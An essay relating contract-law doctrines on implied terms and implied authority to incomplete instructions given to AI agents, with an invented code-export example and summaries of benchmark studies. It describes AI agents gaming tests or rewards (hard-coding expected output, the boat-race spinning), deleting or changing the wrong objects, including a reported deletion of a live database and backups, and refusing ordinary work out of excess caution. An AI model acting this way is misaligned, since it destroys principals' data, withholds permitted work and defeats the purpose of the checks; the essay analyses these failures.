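# Implied Terms, Fitness for Purpose and Trade Usage as Gap-Fillers in Incomplete Instructions to AI Agents

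## How contracts and instructions come to have gaps

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Its express terms are those the parties stated in words. No set of words covers everything that can happen, so courts also enforce implied terms, which bind the parties although nobody stated them. Judges draw these terms from the facts of the deal, general rules of law or custom, which lawyers call gap-filling. A similar need arises when someone gives a task to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. The principal (the person or organization for whom a human or AI agent works) types a sentence or two and leaves the rest unsaid, so an agent that considers only the typed words can follow them exactly and still produce something useless.

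Writers in both fields have noticed the likeness between incomplete contracts and incomplete instructions. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare AI systems that work under imperfectly specified objectives with the implied authority of a human agent, which is the power to do unstated things that the assignment reasonably requires. A law article, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), suggests that a principal's instructions to an AI system may become the operative expression of what the principal wanted. Still, the likeness is an analogy. A party to a contract has to be a "person", and the list of persons in the New York State Senate's *General Definitions*, part of the state's version of the Uniform Commercial Code (a model commercial statute that American states enact), includes individuals, corporations, governments and other legal entities, but not software.

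### Express terms, implied terms and the three routes between them

The New York definitions distinguish an "agreement" from a "contract." An agreement is the bargain the parties actually made, which a court finds in their language or infers from the circumstances, including their earlier dealings and the practices of their trade. A contract is the total legal obligation that results once other applicable law has supplemented that bargain, so it usually includes more than the document states. According to an official comment on the Code that the D.C. Council publishes, an agreement binds despite missing terms if the parties meant it to and a court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. The more terms they leave open, the less likely it is that they meant to bind themselves.

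English judges sort implied terms by where they come from. In the UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)* (2015), Lord Neuberger described two types. A term implied in fact belongs to one particular contract, and the judge derives it from the express terms, commercial common sense and what both parties knew when they signed. A term implied in law applies to a class of relationships unless the parties expressly exclude it. Marks and Spencer wanted the court to imply a term of the first type. It had paid a full quarter's rent in advance, ended its lease a month into the quarter and wanted the remainder back. The lease was some 70 pages long but had no clause on the point, and the court refused to add one after applying strict tests of necessity and obviousness.

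*Liverpool City Council v Irwin and another*, Estates Gazette's report of a House of Lords decision from the 1970s, illustrates the second type. Mr and Mrs Irwin were council tenants in a maisonette on the ninth and tenth floors of a tower block in Everton. Their paperwork was a sheet headed "Conditions of Tenancy", which listed the tenants' duties but none for the landlord. The lifts kept failing, the stairs lacked lighting, the rubbish chutes blocked, and the Irwins stopped paying rent. Lord Wilberforce reasoned that nobody can live as a tenant at that height without stairs, lifts and chutes, so a tenancy of this kind must place some duty on the landlord to maintain them. He held that the landlord must take reasonable care to keep them in reasonable repair. The Irwins still lost on this point because the evidence did not show that the council had fallen below that standard.

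Lord Cross, in the same case, explained why the type of implication matters. A court laying down a rule for all tenancies, or all sales of goods, asks whether the term would generally be reasonable in such contracts. A court adding a term to one particular contract must require more than reasonableness, because many reasonable terms would improve a contract even though the parties never agreed to them.

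Custom is the third route, though Lord Wilberforce put it first in his list. Merchants' contracts commonly carry terms from an established usage, and a judge who enforces such a term is spelling out what both sides know and would agree to at once if asked. Under the New York definition, usage of trade is part of the agreement.

All of these routes add something to the parties' words, whereas interpretation settles what those words mean. Lord Hoffmann had argued in a 2009 case that implication is part of interpretation, because an implied term only spells out what the document, read against its background, already means. Lord Neuberger, for the majority of the UK Supreme Court, disagreed. He reasoned that the words a court might imply are not there to be read, and that since an implied term may not contradict an express one, the court has to know what the express terms mean before it can add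 anything. He allowed that a judge might occasionally reread the express words afterwards. He also quoted an earlier judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, who called implication "a different and altogether more ambitious undertaking" and thought it needed strict limits for that reason.

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether there is a gap at all. In the UK Supreme Court's *Barton and others v Morris and another* (2023), a company had agreed orally to pay Mr Barton £1.2 million if he introduced a buyer who paid £6.5 million for a London property. He found the buyer, but the price fell to £6 million after it emerged that the site lay in an area reserved for a new railway. The parties had not said what he would get if the property sold for less. He asked for a reasonable fee. The trial judge had awarded him nothing, but had put a reasonable fee at £435,000 in case that decision was wrong.

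Three of the five justices awarded Mr Barton nothing. They found no express term entitling him to a fee, and no term implied in fact, because they could not identify a fee to which both sides would clearly have agreed and because paying one would contradict the bargain. They also found no term implied in law. A 1982 statute entitles a supplier of services to a reasonable charge where the contract has not determined the price, but in their view this contract had. The two dissenters would have awarded him a reasonable fee, since they thought that agreeing a price for one outcome did not rule out a reasonable fee for another. The majority therefore treated the contract's silence about a lower price as a risk Mr Barton had accepted, while the dissenters treated it as a gap.

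Parties can usually avoid such disputes by agreeing on different terms, which displace a default rule but not a mandatory one. The New York State Senate's *Variation by Agreement*, another section of the Code, includes both kinds of rule. Parties may vary the effect of most of the Code's provisions, but they may not disclaim the duties of good faith, diligence, reasonableness and care. They may only set the standards for measuring those duties, provided the standards are not manifestly unreasonable.

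### Why nobody writes a complete contract

A contract that made gap-filling unnecessary would be what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. The Nobel Prize's *Contract Theory* (2016) observes that real contracts run from less than a page to hundreds of pages, and even the long ones have gaps. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 prize in economics with Bengt Holmström, based his theory of incomplete contracts on the impossibility of anticipating every relevant contingency. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains that when a contract cannot settle everything in advance, a great deal depends on who has the right to decide.

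Even a deal that looks complete has gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties almost certainly did not intend to require delivery if a hurricane wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten, but the wording includes neither exception.

The most obvious cause of gaps is that people cannot think of everything, which economists call bounded rationality. Drafting also costs money, and a clause for an unlikely event may cost more than it would save. Some facts are useless in a contract because no court could verify them, or could do so only with expensive evidence. For example, a company can promise a bonus for real effort, but an outsider may be unable to tell effort from the appearance of it. Drafters often use loose language in such cases. The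 Foresight Institute's *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment* summarizes a talk in which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who co-wrote the 2018 paper, noted that lawyers' contracts are full of words like "reasonable" and "best effort".

Some gaps are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may prefer to leave the point to a judge who will have better information when a dispute arises. Bingham added that parties who suspect they will never agree on some eventuality may leave it out and hope it never happens. One side may also avoid raising a contingency because doing so would reveal something it knows. Gap-filling is hard because a term that helps parties who did not foresee an event may override the choice of parties who deliberately left it out, and the document looks the same in both cases.

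Contracts drafted by language models can also have gaps. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents that negotiated contracts with one another and then performed them. The agents left out contingencies they could have expressed in ordinary language, and they broke their contracts when that was convenient. Their contracts were also worth less than those of a simple rule-of-thumb negotiator that makes concessions.

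### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a value to every combination of situation and action, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this function as the counterpart of a contract with a human agent. In their opening example, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points, assuming that a higher score meant better racing. The system scored highly by spinning in circles around targets that earned points, without finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated measure or instruction while defeating its evident purpose.

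Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete, and they compare the causes. The boat example therefore need not be a case of careless design.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Drafters cannot think of every contingency | Designers cannot either, so the system causes side effects nobody considered |
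| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering and design cost money |
| Nobody can describe the fact clearly, or prove it to a court | Nobody yet knows how to build the reward, because the learning problem is unsolved |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties leave the point to a third party if a dispute arises | The designers leave the point to a third party |
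| One side gains from silence or ambiguity | Designers hide information from the system to improve its learning; an advanced system might withhold information to keep its present reward |

The upper rows apply easily to AI systems. The last is a stretch, as the two authors more or less concede, because designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward as people do over contract terms. They also admit a more basic difference, which is that a human agent has her own interests, while an AI system has, in principle, only the goal its designer gave it. They answer that the system pursues the goal as stated, so if that differs from the intended goal, the system and its designer are at odds even if no one planned it.

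Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the part nobody can measure, a result from contract economics that applies directly to instructions that come with a test. A school that pays teachers by exam scores gets more exam practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve it better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a similar example of a robot told to get coffee. The robot must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room, but the designer doesn't think of that as a separate task, and the reward covers only getting the coffee.

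Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the argument to language models, whose rewards developers commonly learn from people's choices. Human raters see two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward function r so that the probability of a rater preferring y₁ is

exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

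This approaches 1 as r(x, y₁) rises further above r(x, y₂). Training then pushes the model toward responses with high r. But raters judge a finite set of prompts, and r is extrapolated to all others. A model rewarded for helpfulness may learn to write long answers because length raises the score. So when a user types an instruction, both the instruction and the reward that shaped the model are incomplete. Stanczak and colleagues treat the user's prompt, too, as the implicit offer of a contract.

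Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incomplete contracts work among people because law and culture supply the missing terms. They borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then meets a vase of water in its path. Its reward covers only the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover on the same terms walks around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job or her reputation, or feel ashamed, and she treats avoiding the vase as part of the deal. She can also tell which obligations nobody would read into the contract, such as finishing the job after the client has locked her out.

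A rule against breaking things would not be an adequate substitute. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will hurt their recovery. The two authors therefore want the machine to predict, as the mover does, what the surrounding community would condemn and to count that against an action, rather than rely on a built-in list of values. They offer this as a conjecture and report no experiment. They also concede that fines and lost business are hard to apply to machines, which leaves open what could take the place of the courts.

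A present-day language model has an advantage over the box-carrying robot because it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing about breakages and blame. Hadfield was cautious about how far this helps, remarking in the talk that GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to predict the next word and not what people thought when they read it. Only experiments can settle how well current agents infer unstated terms.

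### The export task

In an invented example, an online shop keeps its order system in a code repository and lets an AI agent work there. The owner types: "Export last year's orders to CSV for the accountants; the tests in tests/export must pass." CSV is a plain-text format for tables, with one record per line and values usually separated by commas. The tests are small programs that run the export code and compare its output with an expected result.

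"Last year" could mean January to December or the shop's fiscal year, which ends on a different date. CSV files vary in their separators, date formats and character encodings, and the accountants' software may read only one combination. Besides using these ambiguous terms, the owner didn't say whether the file should include the customers' card numbers, which are in the order records beside the names and amounts. The owner also didn't mention a folder of old exports that the agent is able to delete. The exports may be clutter or the only copies.

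One of the tests contains a wrong tax rate, so an export passes it only by using that rate. The agent could also hard-code the expected output, writing it directly into the program so that every test passes whatever the real orders contain. No test checks whether the accountants can use the file.

The owner may have left these points open for different reasons, but the agent gets the same one-line instruction in every case. She probably doesn't know that the tax rate is wrong. She may have thought the year was too obvious to type. She can't easily check the format herself because the accountants have the software, and she may have meant to deal with the old exports later.

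## When an unstated term is necessary or obvious

Marks and Spencer wanted a rent refund that its lease did not provide for, so it needed the court to recognise a term implied in fact. English judges add such a term only if the contract could not sensibly work without it, or if it is too obvious to need writing down. They developed these two tests in disputes over a damaged ship and a sacked director. American agency law has a similar rule about what a representative may do beyond what was mentioned. Together, the tests and the rule offer a fairly practical way to tell when an AI agent is reading too much into an instruction.

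### Business efficacy and the officious bystander

The owners of a ship called the Moorcock agreed with the owners of a Thames jetty to unload her there. According to LawTeacher's *The Moorcock (1889)* (2021), the ship had to settle on the river bed at low water. The jetty's owners did not control the river bed and had not checked whether it was safe. It was uneven and damaged the ship.

The contract contained no promise about the river bed, but the Court of Appeal still found the jetty's owners liable, because nobody could use the jetty as agreed without grounding a ship beside it. Lord Justice Bowen explained that judges imply a term to give a deal the efficacy "both parties must have intended that at all events it should have", which lawyers call the business efficacy test. The implied term required the owners to take reasonable care to find out whether the river bed, which they did not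 own, was safe, but not to guarantee that it was.

The other test comes from a 1939 case about Mr Shirlaw, whom Southern Foundries had appointed managing director for a fixed number of years. Another company took over Southern Foundries, changed its articles of association (a company's internal rules) and used the new rules to remove him from the board, which also ended his job. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that Southern Foundries had impliedly promised not to remove him during those years, and he kept his £12,000 in damages.

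Lord Justice MacKinnon, in the majority, imagined an officious bystander interrupting the negotiations to suggest writing down the missing term. A judge may imply the term if both parties would "testily suppress him with a common 'Oh, of course!'" The test can be hard to apply. The third judge, Sir Wilfrid Greene, did not accept that the company had made the promise that the majority implied, although he agreed that it had impliedly promised not to rewrite its articles to give anyone a power to remove Mr Shirlaw.

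### The five conditions of BP Refinery

In 1977 the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, decided the Australian case BP Refinery v Shire of Hastings. Lord Simon set out five conditions for implying a term, which the UK Supreme Court later took as its starting point in Marks and Spencer. The term must be reasonable and equitable. It must be necessary for business efficacy, so a judge will not add it if the contract is effective without it. It must also be so obvious that it goes without saying, be capable of clear expression, and not contradict an express term.

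Lord Neuberger doubted that the first condition, reasonableness, adds much, since a term that meets the others is unlikely to be unreasonable. He also thought that necessity and obviousness could be alternatives, though he expected few cases in which a term met only one of them. Necessity involves a value judgment, and a term can be necessary even if the contract could physically be performed without it. Lord Neuberger liked Lord Sumption's suggestion, made during the hearing, that a term is necessary if the contract would lack commercial or practical coherence without it.

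Clear expression matters because a judge who cannot write the term down can hardly claim that the parties had it in mind. A related difficulty arises when several different terms would fill the gap. In 1973 the House of Lords refused to add a term to a building contract because at least four alternatives were available, and the UK Supreme Court later cited the case. Sir Thomas Bingham said in 1995 that it is not enough that the parties would have wanted some provision had they foreseen the problem. There must also have been only one solution, or one that they would without doubt have preferred to the others.

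An earlier judgment by Bingham illustrates several of the conditions. A missile struck the APJ Priti, a chartered ship, during her voyage, and her owners argued that the charterers had impliedly promised that the port they named would be safe. Bingham refused to imply the promise because the parties might have left it out on purpose, the charter worked without it, and it would have fitted poorly with the express terms.

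Lord Neuberger described the people who answer the imagined bystander as reasonable people in the parties' position on the day they made the contract, rather than the actual parties. The date matters because these disputes nearly always reach a judge after something has gone wrong, when it is easy to see which term would have produced a fair result. Bingham called it "tempting, but wrong" to write that term into the contract.

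### The Marks and Spencer lease

Marks and Spencer rented four floors of an office building in Paddington, London, on near-identical leases that ran until February 2018. The judges used the third-floor lease as their example. The tenant could end it early, on 24 January 2012, by giving six months' notice, provided the tenant owed no rent on that date and had paid the landlord a year's rent at the original rate (£919,800) plus tax.

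Marks and Spencer gave notice in July 2011. Just before Christmas it paid the rent for the quarter from 25 December to 24 March, £309,172.25 plus tax, and in mid-January it paid the £919,800. The lease ended on 24 January, with two months of the quarter still to run. Marks and Spencer asked for a refund of the rent for those two months, about £200,000. The trial judge held that the lease contained an implied term requiring the refund, but the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court disagreed.

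Lord Neuberger thought the tenant, Marks and Spencer, had a strong case. The quarter's rent was the price of using the floor for a quarter, so keeping all of it gave the landlord a windfall. He also accepted that it was capricious for the rent owed to depend on when Marks and Spencer paid the £919,800. Had it paid before Christmas, everyone would have known that the lease was about to end, and it would have owed only a month's rent.

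However, experienced solicitors had negotiated the lease, and it already covered payments and early termination in some detail. It included the £919,800 payment, the condition about unpaid rent, and the landlord's agreement to give the tenant £150,000 if the tenant stayed. The parties had evidently thought about who should pay whom, and an unwritten refund of £200,000 due the day after a written payment of £919,800 would be odd.

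The legal background was even harder for the tenant to overcome, because courts had held since 1900 that a landlord may keep rent paid in advance when a lease ends partway through the period. The solicitors drafted the lease against that default rule, so their silence most naturally meant that they had left it in place. Lord Neuberger said that only a very clear case would justify implying the opposite, such as a lease that was unworkable or absurd without the refund. This lease was workable without it, though a little unfair. He also said it was "necessary but not sufficient" that a term seem fair or that the parties would have agreed to it if asked. The term must also be necessary or obvious.

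### Lord Hoffmann's single question

Lord Neuberger rejected Lord Hoffmann's view that implication is part of interpretation, which Lord Hoffmann had set out in the Privy Council's decision in *Attorney General of Belize & Ors v Belize Telecom Ltd & Anor* (2009). The case concerned the company that ran Belize's telephones. Under its articles, anyone who held a special share and enough "C" shares to make up 37.5% of the share capital could appoint two of the eight directors, and only a shareholder in that position could remove them. A buyer acquired enough shares in 2004 and appointed the two directors, but it defaulted on its debts, and in February 2005 the government took back many of the shares. The buyer still had the special share but fell below 37.5%, so nobody could remove the two directors. The articles did not provide for this situation.

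Belize's Court of Appeal saw no need to imply a term into the company's articles. The Privy Council reversed that decision, and Mondaq's *how many judges does it take to remove a director* reports that the two directors had to leave office. The articles as a whole matched each shareholder's power over the board to its stake in the company, so it made no sense to have directors whom nobody could remove.

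Hoffmann wrote that when a contract does not provide for an event, the usual inference is that nothing is to happen and any loss lies where it falls. But sometimes a reasonable reader who knows the background would conclude that something must happen. He thought the only question was what the document as a whole would reasonably be understood to mean, and that business efficacy, the bystander and the five conditions were different ways of putting that question.

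He saw a danger in treating each of them as a separate test. Parties may be able to perform every express duty and still get a result that contradicts what any reasonable reader would take the contract to mean. The bystander test can also lead to pointless argument about how the two particular parties would have replied. A term may be obvious only after careful study of a complicated document, so it would not matter if the parties had answered the bystander with "Could you please explain that again?"

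Several scholars preferred this approach. McLauchlan, in *Construction and Implication*, defended the idea that a judge who looks for an implied term is still finding the contract's objective meaning. After the Marks and Spencer judgment, McCunn (2016), in *Belize It or Not*, called the return to separate tests a backward step that could make the law incoherent and unprincipled. One argument for their side is Hoffmann's own point that courts have no power to change what a contract means, so an implied term is easier to justify if it was part of the meaning all along than if a judge added it.

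Davies, in *Recent developments in the law of implied terms*, thought Hoffmann's approach was too liberal and that the older tests were better at keeping implied terms rare. Kennedy, in *Marks & Spencer v BNP Paribas*, welcomed the Supreme Court's insistence on necessity but complained that the judgments contained several versions of the test.

Lord Neuberger called Hoffmann's account a "characteristically inspired discussion rather than authoritative guidance". The disagreement may not change many results in court. All five justices agreed that Hoffmann had never relaxed the requirement of necessity, and Lord Carnwath, who defended him at length, also rejected the refund. The disagreement probably matters more for an AI agent, because a language model processes a prompt together with everything else in its context, which resembles Hoffmann's single exercise. The older tests have a practical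 advantage here because they require a separate step where the reader has to notice that it is adding something.

### Implied authority

The tests so far concern what the parties owe each other. An agent more often needs to know what it may do, which agency law addresses directly. Riedl and Desai rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. An agent's actual authority covers what the principal expressed or implied, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The limit is the agent's reasonable understanding of the principal's instructions and objectives when it decides how to act.

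Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent may choose one. If the principal also sets a limit of $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m., the agent may reasonably pick a $95 service over a $75 one that has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 exceeds the authority given and may have to pay the extra $50. The need for on-time delivery permits the agent to choose the more expensive carrier, but not to ignore the price limit or send other documents.

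Agency law differs from the contract tests in two ways that affect AI agents. First, a judge determines implied terms as of the day the contract was made, whereas an agent's authority depends on what it understands when it acts. If an agent learns halfway through a task that a folder contains the only copies of something, it may lose its authority to delete the folder even though nobody has changed the instruction. Second, an agent may choose when several options would satisfy the instruction. No particular carrier for the overnight letter could be an implied term under Bingham's rule, because several would do, but the agent may use any of them.

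Circumstances can make the principal's objective hard to infer. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent buys groceries for someone who presumably wants the best price, and an outbreak of bird flu has just made eggs expensive. The agent has to weigh the cost against going without a staple food.

They do not treat software as the equal of a human agent, but they think training that makes models better at following instructions also makes them better at inferring what the instructions leave out, so an agent with a harmless goal is increasingly unlikely to do its user obvious harm by accident. They also point out that a bank can often reverse a mistaken purchase. Other mistakes, such as deleting a file that has no backup, are permanent.

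### A check on reading too much into an instruction

The contract tests and the agency rule can be combined into questions about any act that an instruction does not mention.

| Legal rule | Question about the unmentioned act |
|---|---|
| Clear expression | Can the supposed permission be written in one sentence that names the thing to be changed? |
| One solution | Do the words and the surroundings point to one target, or would several fit? |
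| Business efficacy | Would the task fail, or make no practical sense, without the act? |
| Officious bystander | Would a reasonable principal reply "of course", without first asking which one or why? |
| No contradiction | Does the act conflict with anything the principal did say? |
| Evident objective | Does the act serve what the principal wanted from this task, given what the agent knows now? |

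Following Lord Neuberger, an act needs to satisfy only business efficacy or the bystander's "of course", but it must also pass the other four tests. The warning from the refund case applies to all of them. Even if an agent is right that its principal would probably like a tidier folder, that alone doesn't give it authority to tidy the folder.

### What agents did with vague instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents overstep in this way. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks in running software and servers, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior. One case that prompted the work was the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's live database and backups while working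 on a task in the company's test environment.

For each family, the researchers kept the computer environment and the correct action fixed and varied only the wording of the instruction. They varied how clearly it stated the intended action, in four steps, and how precisely it identified the target, also in four steps, from a full name down to phrases like "the old one" that matched several candidates. They also varied whether it placed the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one, where a mistake would spread. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all.

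Five combinations of model and agent software then ran the prompts without anyone confirming their commands. A program compared the system's state before and after each run and recorded whether the agent had performed the intended action, touched the wrong object or done more than the task required.

Ji and colleagues' main result is that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of acted runs, which exclude runs where the agent did nothing. Their abstract has "runs" where their introduction has "acted runs", but their detailed results show that the latter is correct. For example, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 overstepped in 27.0% of all its runs and completed the task safely in 21.4%. It therefore acted in 48.4% of runs, and 27.0 divided by 48.4 is 55.8%. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%.

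The choice of denominator affects how the agents compare. Among runs in which the agent acted, DeepSeek-v4, running in the OpenCode software, and Claude Code with Haiku overstepped at almost the same rate. But DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of all runs, so it overstepped in 46.3% of all runs.

Safety fell most when the target was vague. When the instruction fully named the target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, compared with 8.6% at the vaguest level. The share of runs that affected a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Safety fell less when the intended action was vague, from 50.9% to 29.4% of runs, apparently because an agent can often work out what to do once it knows which object is meant.

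Some of the fall with vaguer targets follows from the design, because if "the old one" matches several objects, an agent that picks one will usually be wrong. It is more telling that agents still picked one and acted in 36.4–81.3% of runs at the vaguest level, depending on the combination. A lawyer would have stopped instead of picking, because these prompts, like the building contract with four possible terms, fail the one-solution test.

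Signs of wide consequences made almost no difference to how often agents acted or how safely. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the work seemed contained and in 64.0% when the prompt placed it on shared or production systems, and about 42–43% of the runs in which they acted were safe in both cases. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a vague target gives the agent something to ask the user, whereas a warning about consequences signals danger without pointing to any missing fact, so the agent carries on with the action it has already chosen.

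That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also note that two levels of risk are a weaker contrast than four levels of vagueness. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system may also have found little to confirm the warning. Still, Hoffmann's reasonable reader weighs the practical consequences of each reading of a document, and these agents mostly did not.

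The results count against Riedl and Desai's optimism about accidents, at least for the models tested, which were small or older ones, including Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini. Stronger models may infer targets better or stop more often. The researchers also credited only one correct action per task, so they may have marked some defensible choices as errors. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about the best agents at the end of 2026. The difference between vague targets and vague intentions is more likely to persist as models improve, because even a better model cannot recover a name that appears in neither the prompt nor the surroundings.

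### Old files, and when the tests are too strict

In the export task, the agent can write the new file without touching the folder of old exports, so it doesn't need to delete them. If a bystander suggested deleting them, the owner would probably ask which files he meant and whether anyone had copies. Deleting them also doesn't help the accountants, so the agent has no implied authority to do it and should leave the folder alone.

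The same strictness would be a nuisance if an agent applied it to everything. Lord Neuberger was describing detailed commercial contracts, and an omission from a 70-page lease drafted by solicitors may well be deliberate. A one-line instruction leaves out nearly everything, so an omission is weak evidence that the principal decided against something. An agent that demanded strict necessity could not choose a file name or create a folder for its output, since other names and folders would also work. Implied authority handles these cases better because it covers incidental acts and lets the agent choose among acceptable means.

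UnderSpecBench also has some evidence of excessive caution. Even when the prompt fully named the target, the five combinations acted in only 51.7–82.9% of runs. Not all of the remaining runs were excessively cautious, because some of those prompts were vague about the action, and stopping to ask can be the right response to that.

It makes sense to reserve the strict tests for acts that would be hard to undo or would affect things outside the task, and to leave ordinary choices of method to implied authority. Similarly, Ji and colleagues consider full autonomy reasonable when a task changes a single bounded object, but want a person to approve changes to shared systems such as deployment and network traffic. Agents exceeded the permitted scope at a rate of 59.8% in those systems, compared with 14.4% for tasks such as closing issues and assigning work. Their easiest suggestion is for the user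 to name the exact thing to be changed, which can remove most of the guesswork.

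## How well people and language models predict missing terms

The tests for implied terms are useful only if a reader can work out what the parties would have said. Many contract scholars doubt that a reader can, because they assume the rest of a contract reveals little about a point it omits, which leaves the judge to fall back on legal defaults or her own idea of good policy. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman tested that assumption in their August 2026 article *Generative Gap Filling*.

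### Hiding clauses in real contracts

Arbel and Hoffman used a method called masking. It comes from the training of language models, in which a program hides part of a text and the model learns to predict it. They took signed contracts, removed a clause the parties had negotiated, and gave readers the rest along with an invented dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers chose among four outcomes. Arbel and Hoffman had the missing clause, so they could mark each answer right or wrong, which nobody can do in most real disputes about gaps.

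The three contracts in the study came from court files. In the first, a talent agency had booked a rapper for a European tour. In the invented dispute, he is injured in a fall and cancels a show, but the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission whatever the reason for the cancellation, unless the agency had been grossly negligent.

The second contract gave a law firm a third of anything an injured worker recovered before it filed a complaint and 40% of anything he recovered afterwards. A day after signing, the worker accepted $60,000 directly from his employer's lawyers without telling the firm. The hidden clause entitled the firm to its full percentage. In the third contract, a tea company agreed to buy all its bottles from one manufacturer. The company mentioned that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them after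 the manufacturer had made them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for bottles made in response to a forecast as well as a purchase order.

The readers were 465 members of the public recruited online, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Six language models also did the task 20 times each, seeing two of the three contracts per run. Guessing would score 25%. The public scored 55%, the students slightly more, the lawyers 59% and the models 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes, while the weakest model, GLM 5.1, scored 70%. The lawyers' lead over the other people was not statistically significant, and people's scores depended heavily on the contract. The public got the law firm's fee right 71% of the time but the agency's commission only 32% of the time.

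A correct answer led to a second question about the details of the hidden clause. The models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time and people about 26%, while guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. On the bottle contract, the models correctly said in 84 of 120 runs that the tea company had to pay, but they never chose the right price. They nearly always picked the price printed elsewhere in the contract, whereas the hidden clause used current prices, or material costs plus storage. Lord Simon's condition of clear expression requires the term itself, but the models could often tell who would win without being able to write it.

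### How much came from the contract itself

A model might do well on these questions just by relying on what such contracts usually contain. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contracts and gave the models only the titles and the disputes, and accuracy fell to 68%. It barely changed for the law firm and bottle contracts but dropped almost to chance for the agency contract. When they rewrote each contract to favor the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. They called the models "excessively obstinate" in sticking to their predictions.

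The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The result with the contract withheld fits that estimate, since general knowledge took the models from 25% to 68% and reading the contract added another 20 points.

A further test used similar questions that models built from 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. The same six models scored 87% overall, and none scored below 84%. Memorization is unlikely to explain the results for at least GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because 112 of the contracts were filed after those two finished training. Accuracy was 98% for promissory notes, which are fairly standard, but 61% for indemnification clauses, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses.

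The biggest difference was between ordinary and unusual terms. When the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, the models were right 93.6% of the time. When it reversed the default, they were right 59.8% of the time. All six missed the same five contracts, and all five clauses reversed a default. One license, for example, let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent. (A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the split is approximate.)

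Arbel and Hoffman point out that the models' 60% is still higher than the score of any group of people they tested, but none of those people read the unusual contracts. The lawyers scored 59% on the original three contracts, so nobody knows how they would have done on the clauses the models got wrong.

Another test used yes-or-no questions about 145 agreements. The researchers selected disputes that other models mostly got wrong from the description alone. Reading the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%, but 49% is no better than random guessing.

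### Objections and replies

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) criticize earlier work in which Arbel and Hoffman asked language models what disputed contract wording meant. They argue that the method has two gaps: a reliability gap, where trivial changes alter the answer, and an epistemic gap, where even a stable answer measures the wrong thing.

Their main example is a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The model in the earlier work favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but its successor favored the first by more than 2 to 1. The successor's answer also changed with the phrasing, from "first" in "the ___ filing" to "second" in "the date of the ___ filing".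 When Grimmelmann and colleagues made the question multiple choice, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of about 91% whichever filing it stood for. GPT-4 models seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but one of them chose the second filing 18% of the time, and 49% when the spouses' names were swapped.

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested the effect of rewording on a larger scale, using 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that he found the models unreliable, in ways that varied with the model, its training and how its output was read. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), a group of linguists and a law professor, add that users can exploit this sensitivity to wording to get the answer they already wanted.

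Masking addresses part of this criticism. Grimmelmann and colleagues argued that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning", but the hidden clause provides one against which predictions can be checked. Arbel and Hoffman also shuffled the answer options, and their six models, newer than those in the prenuptial example, mostly agreed with one another.

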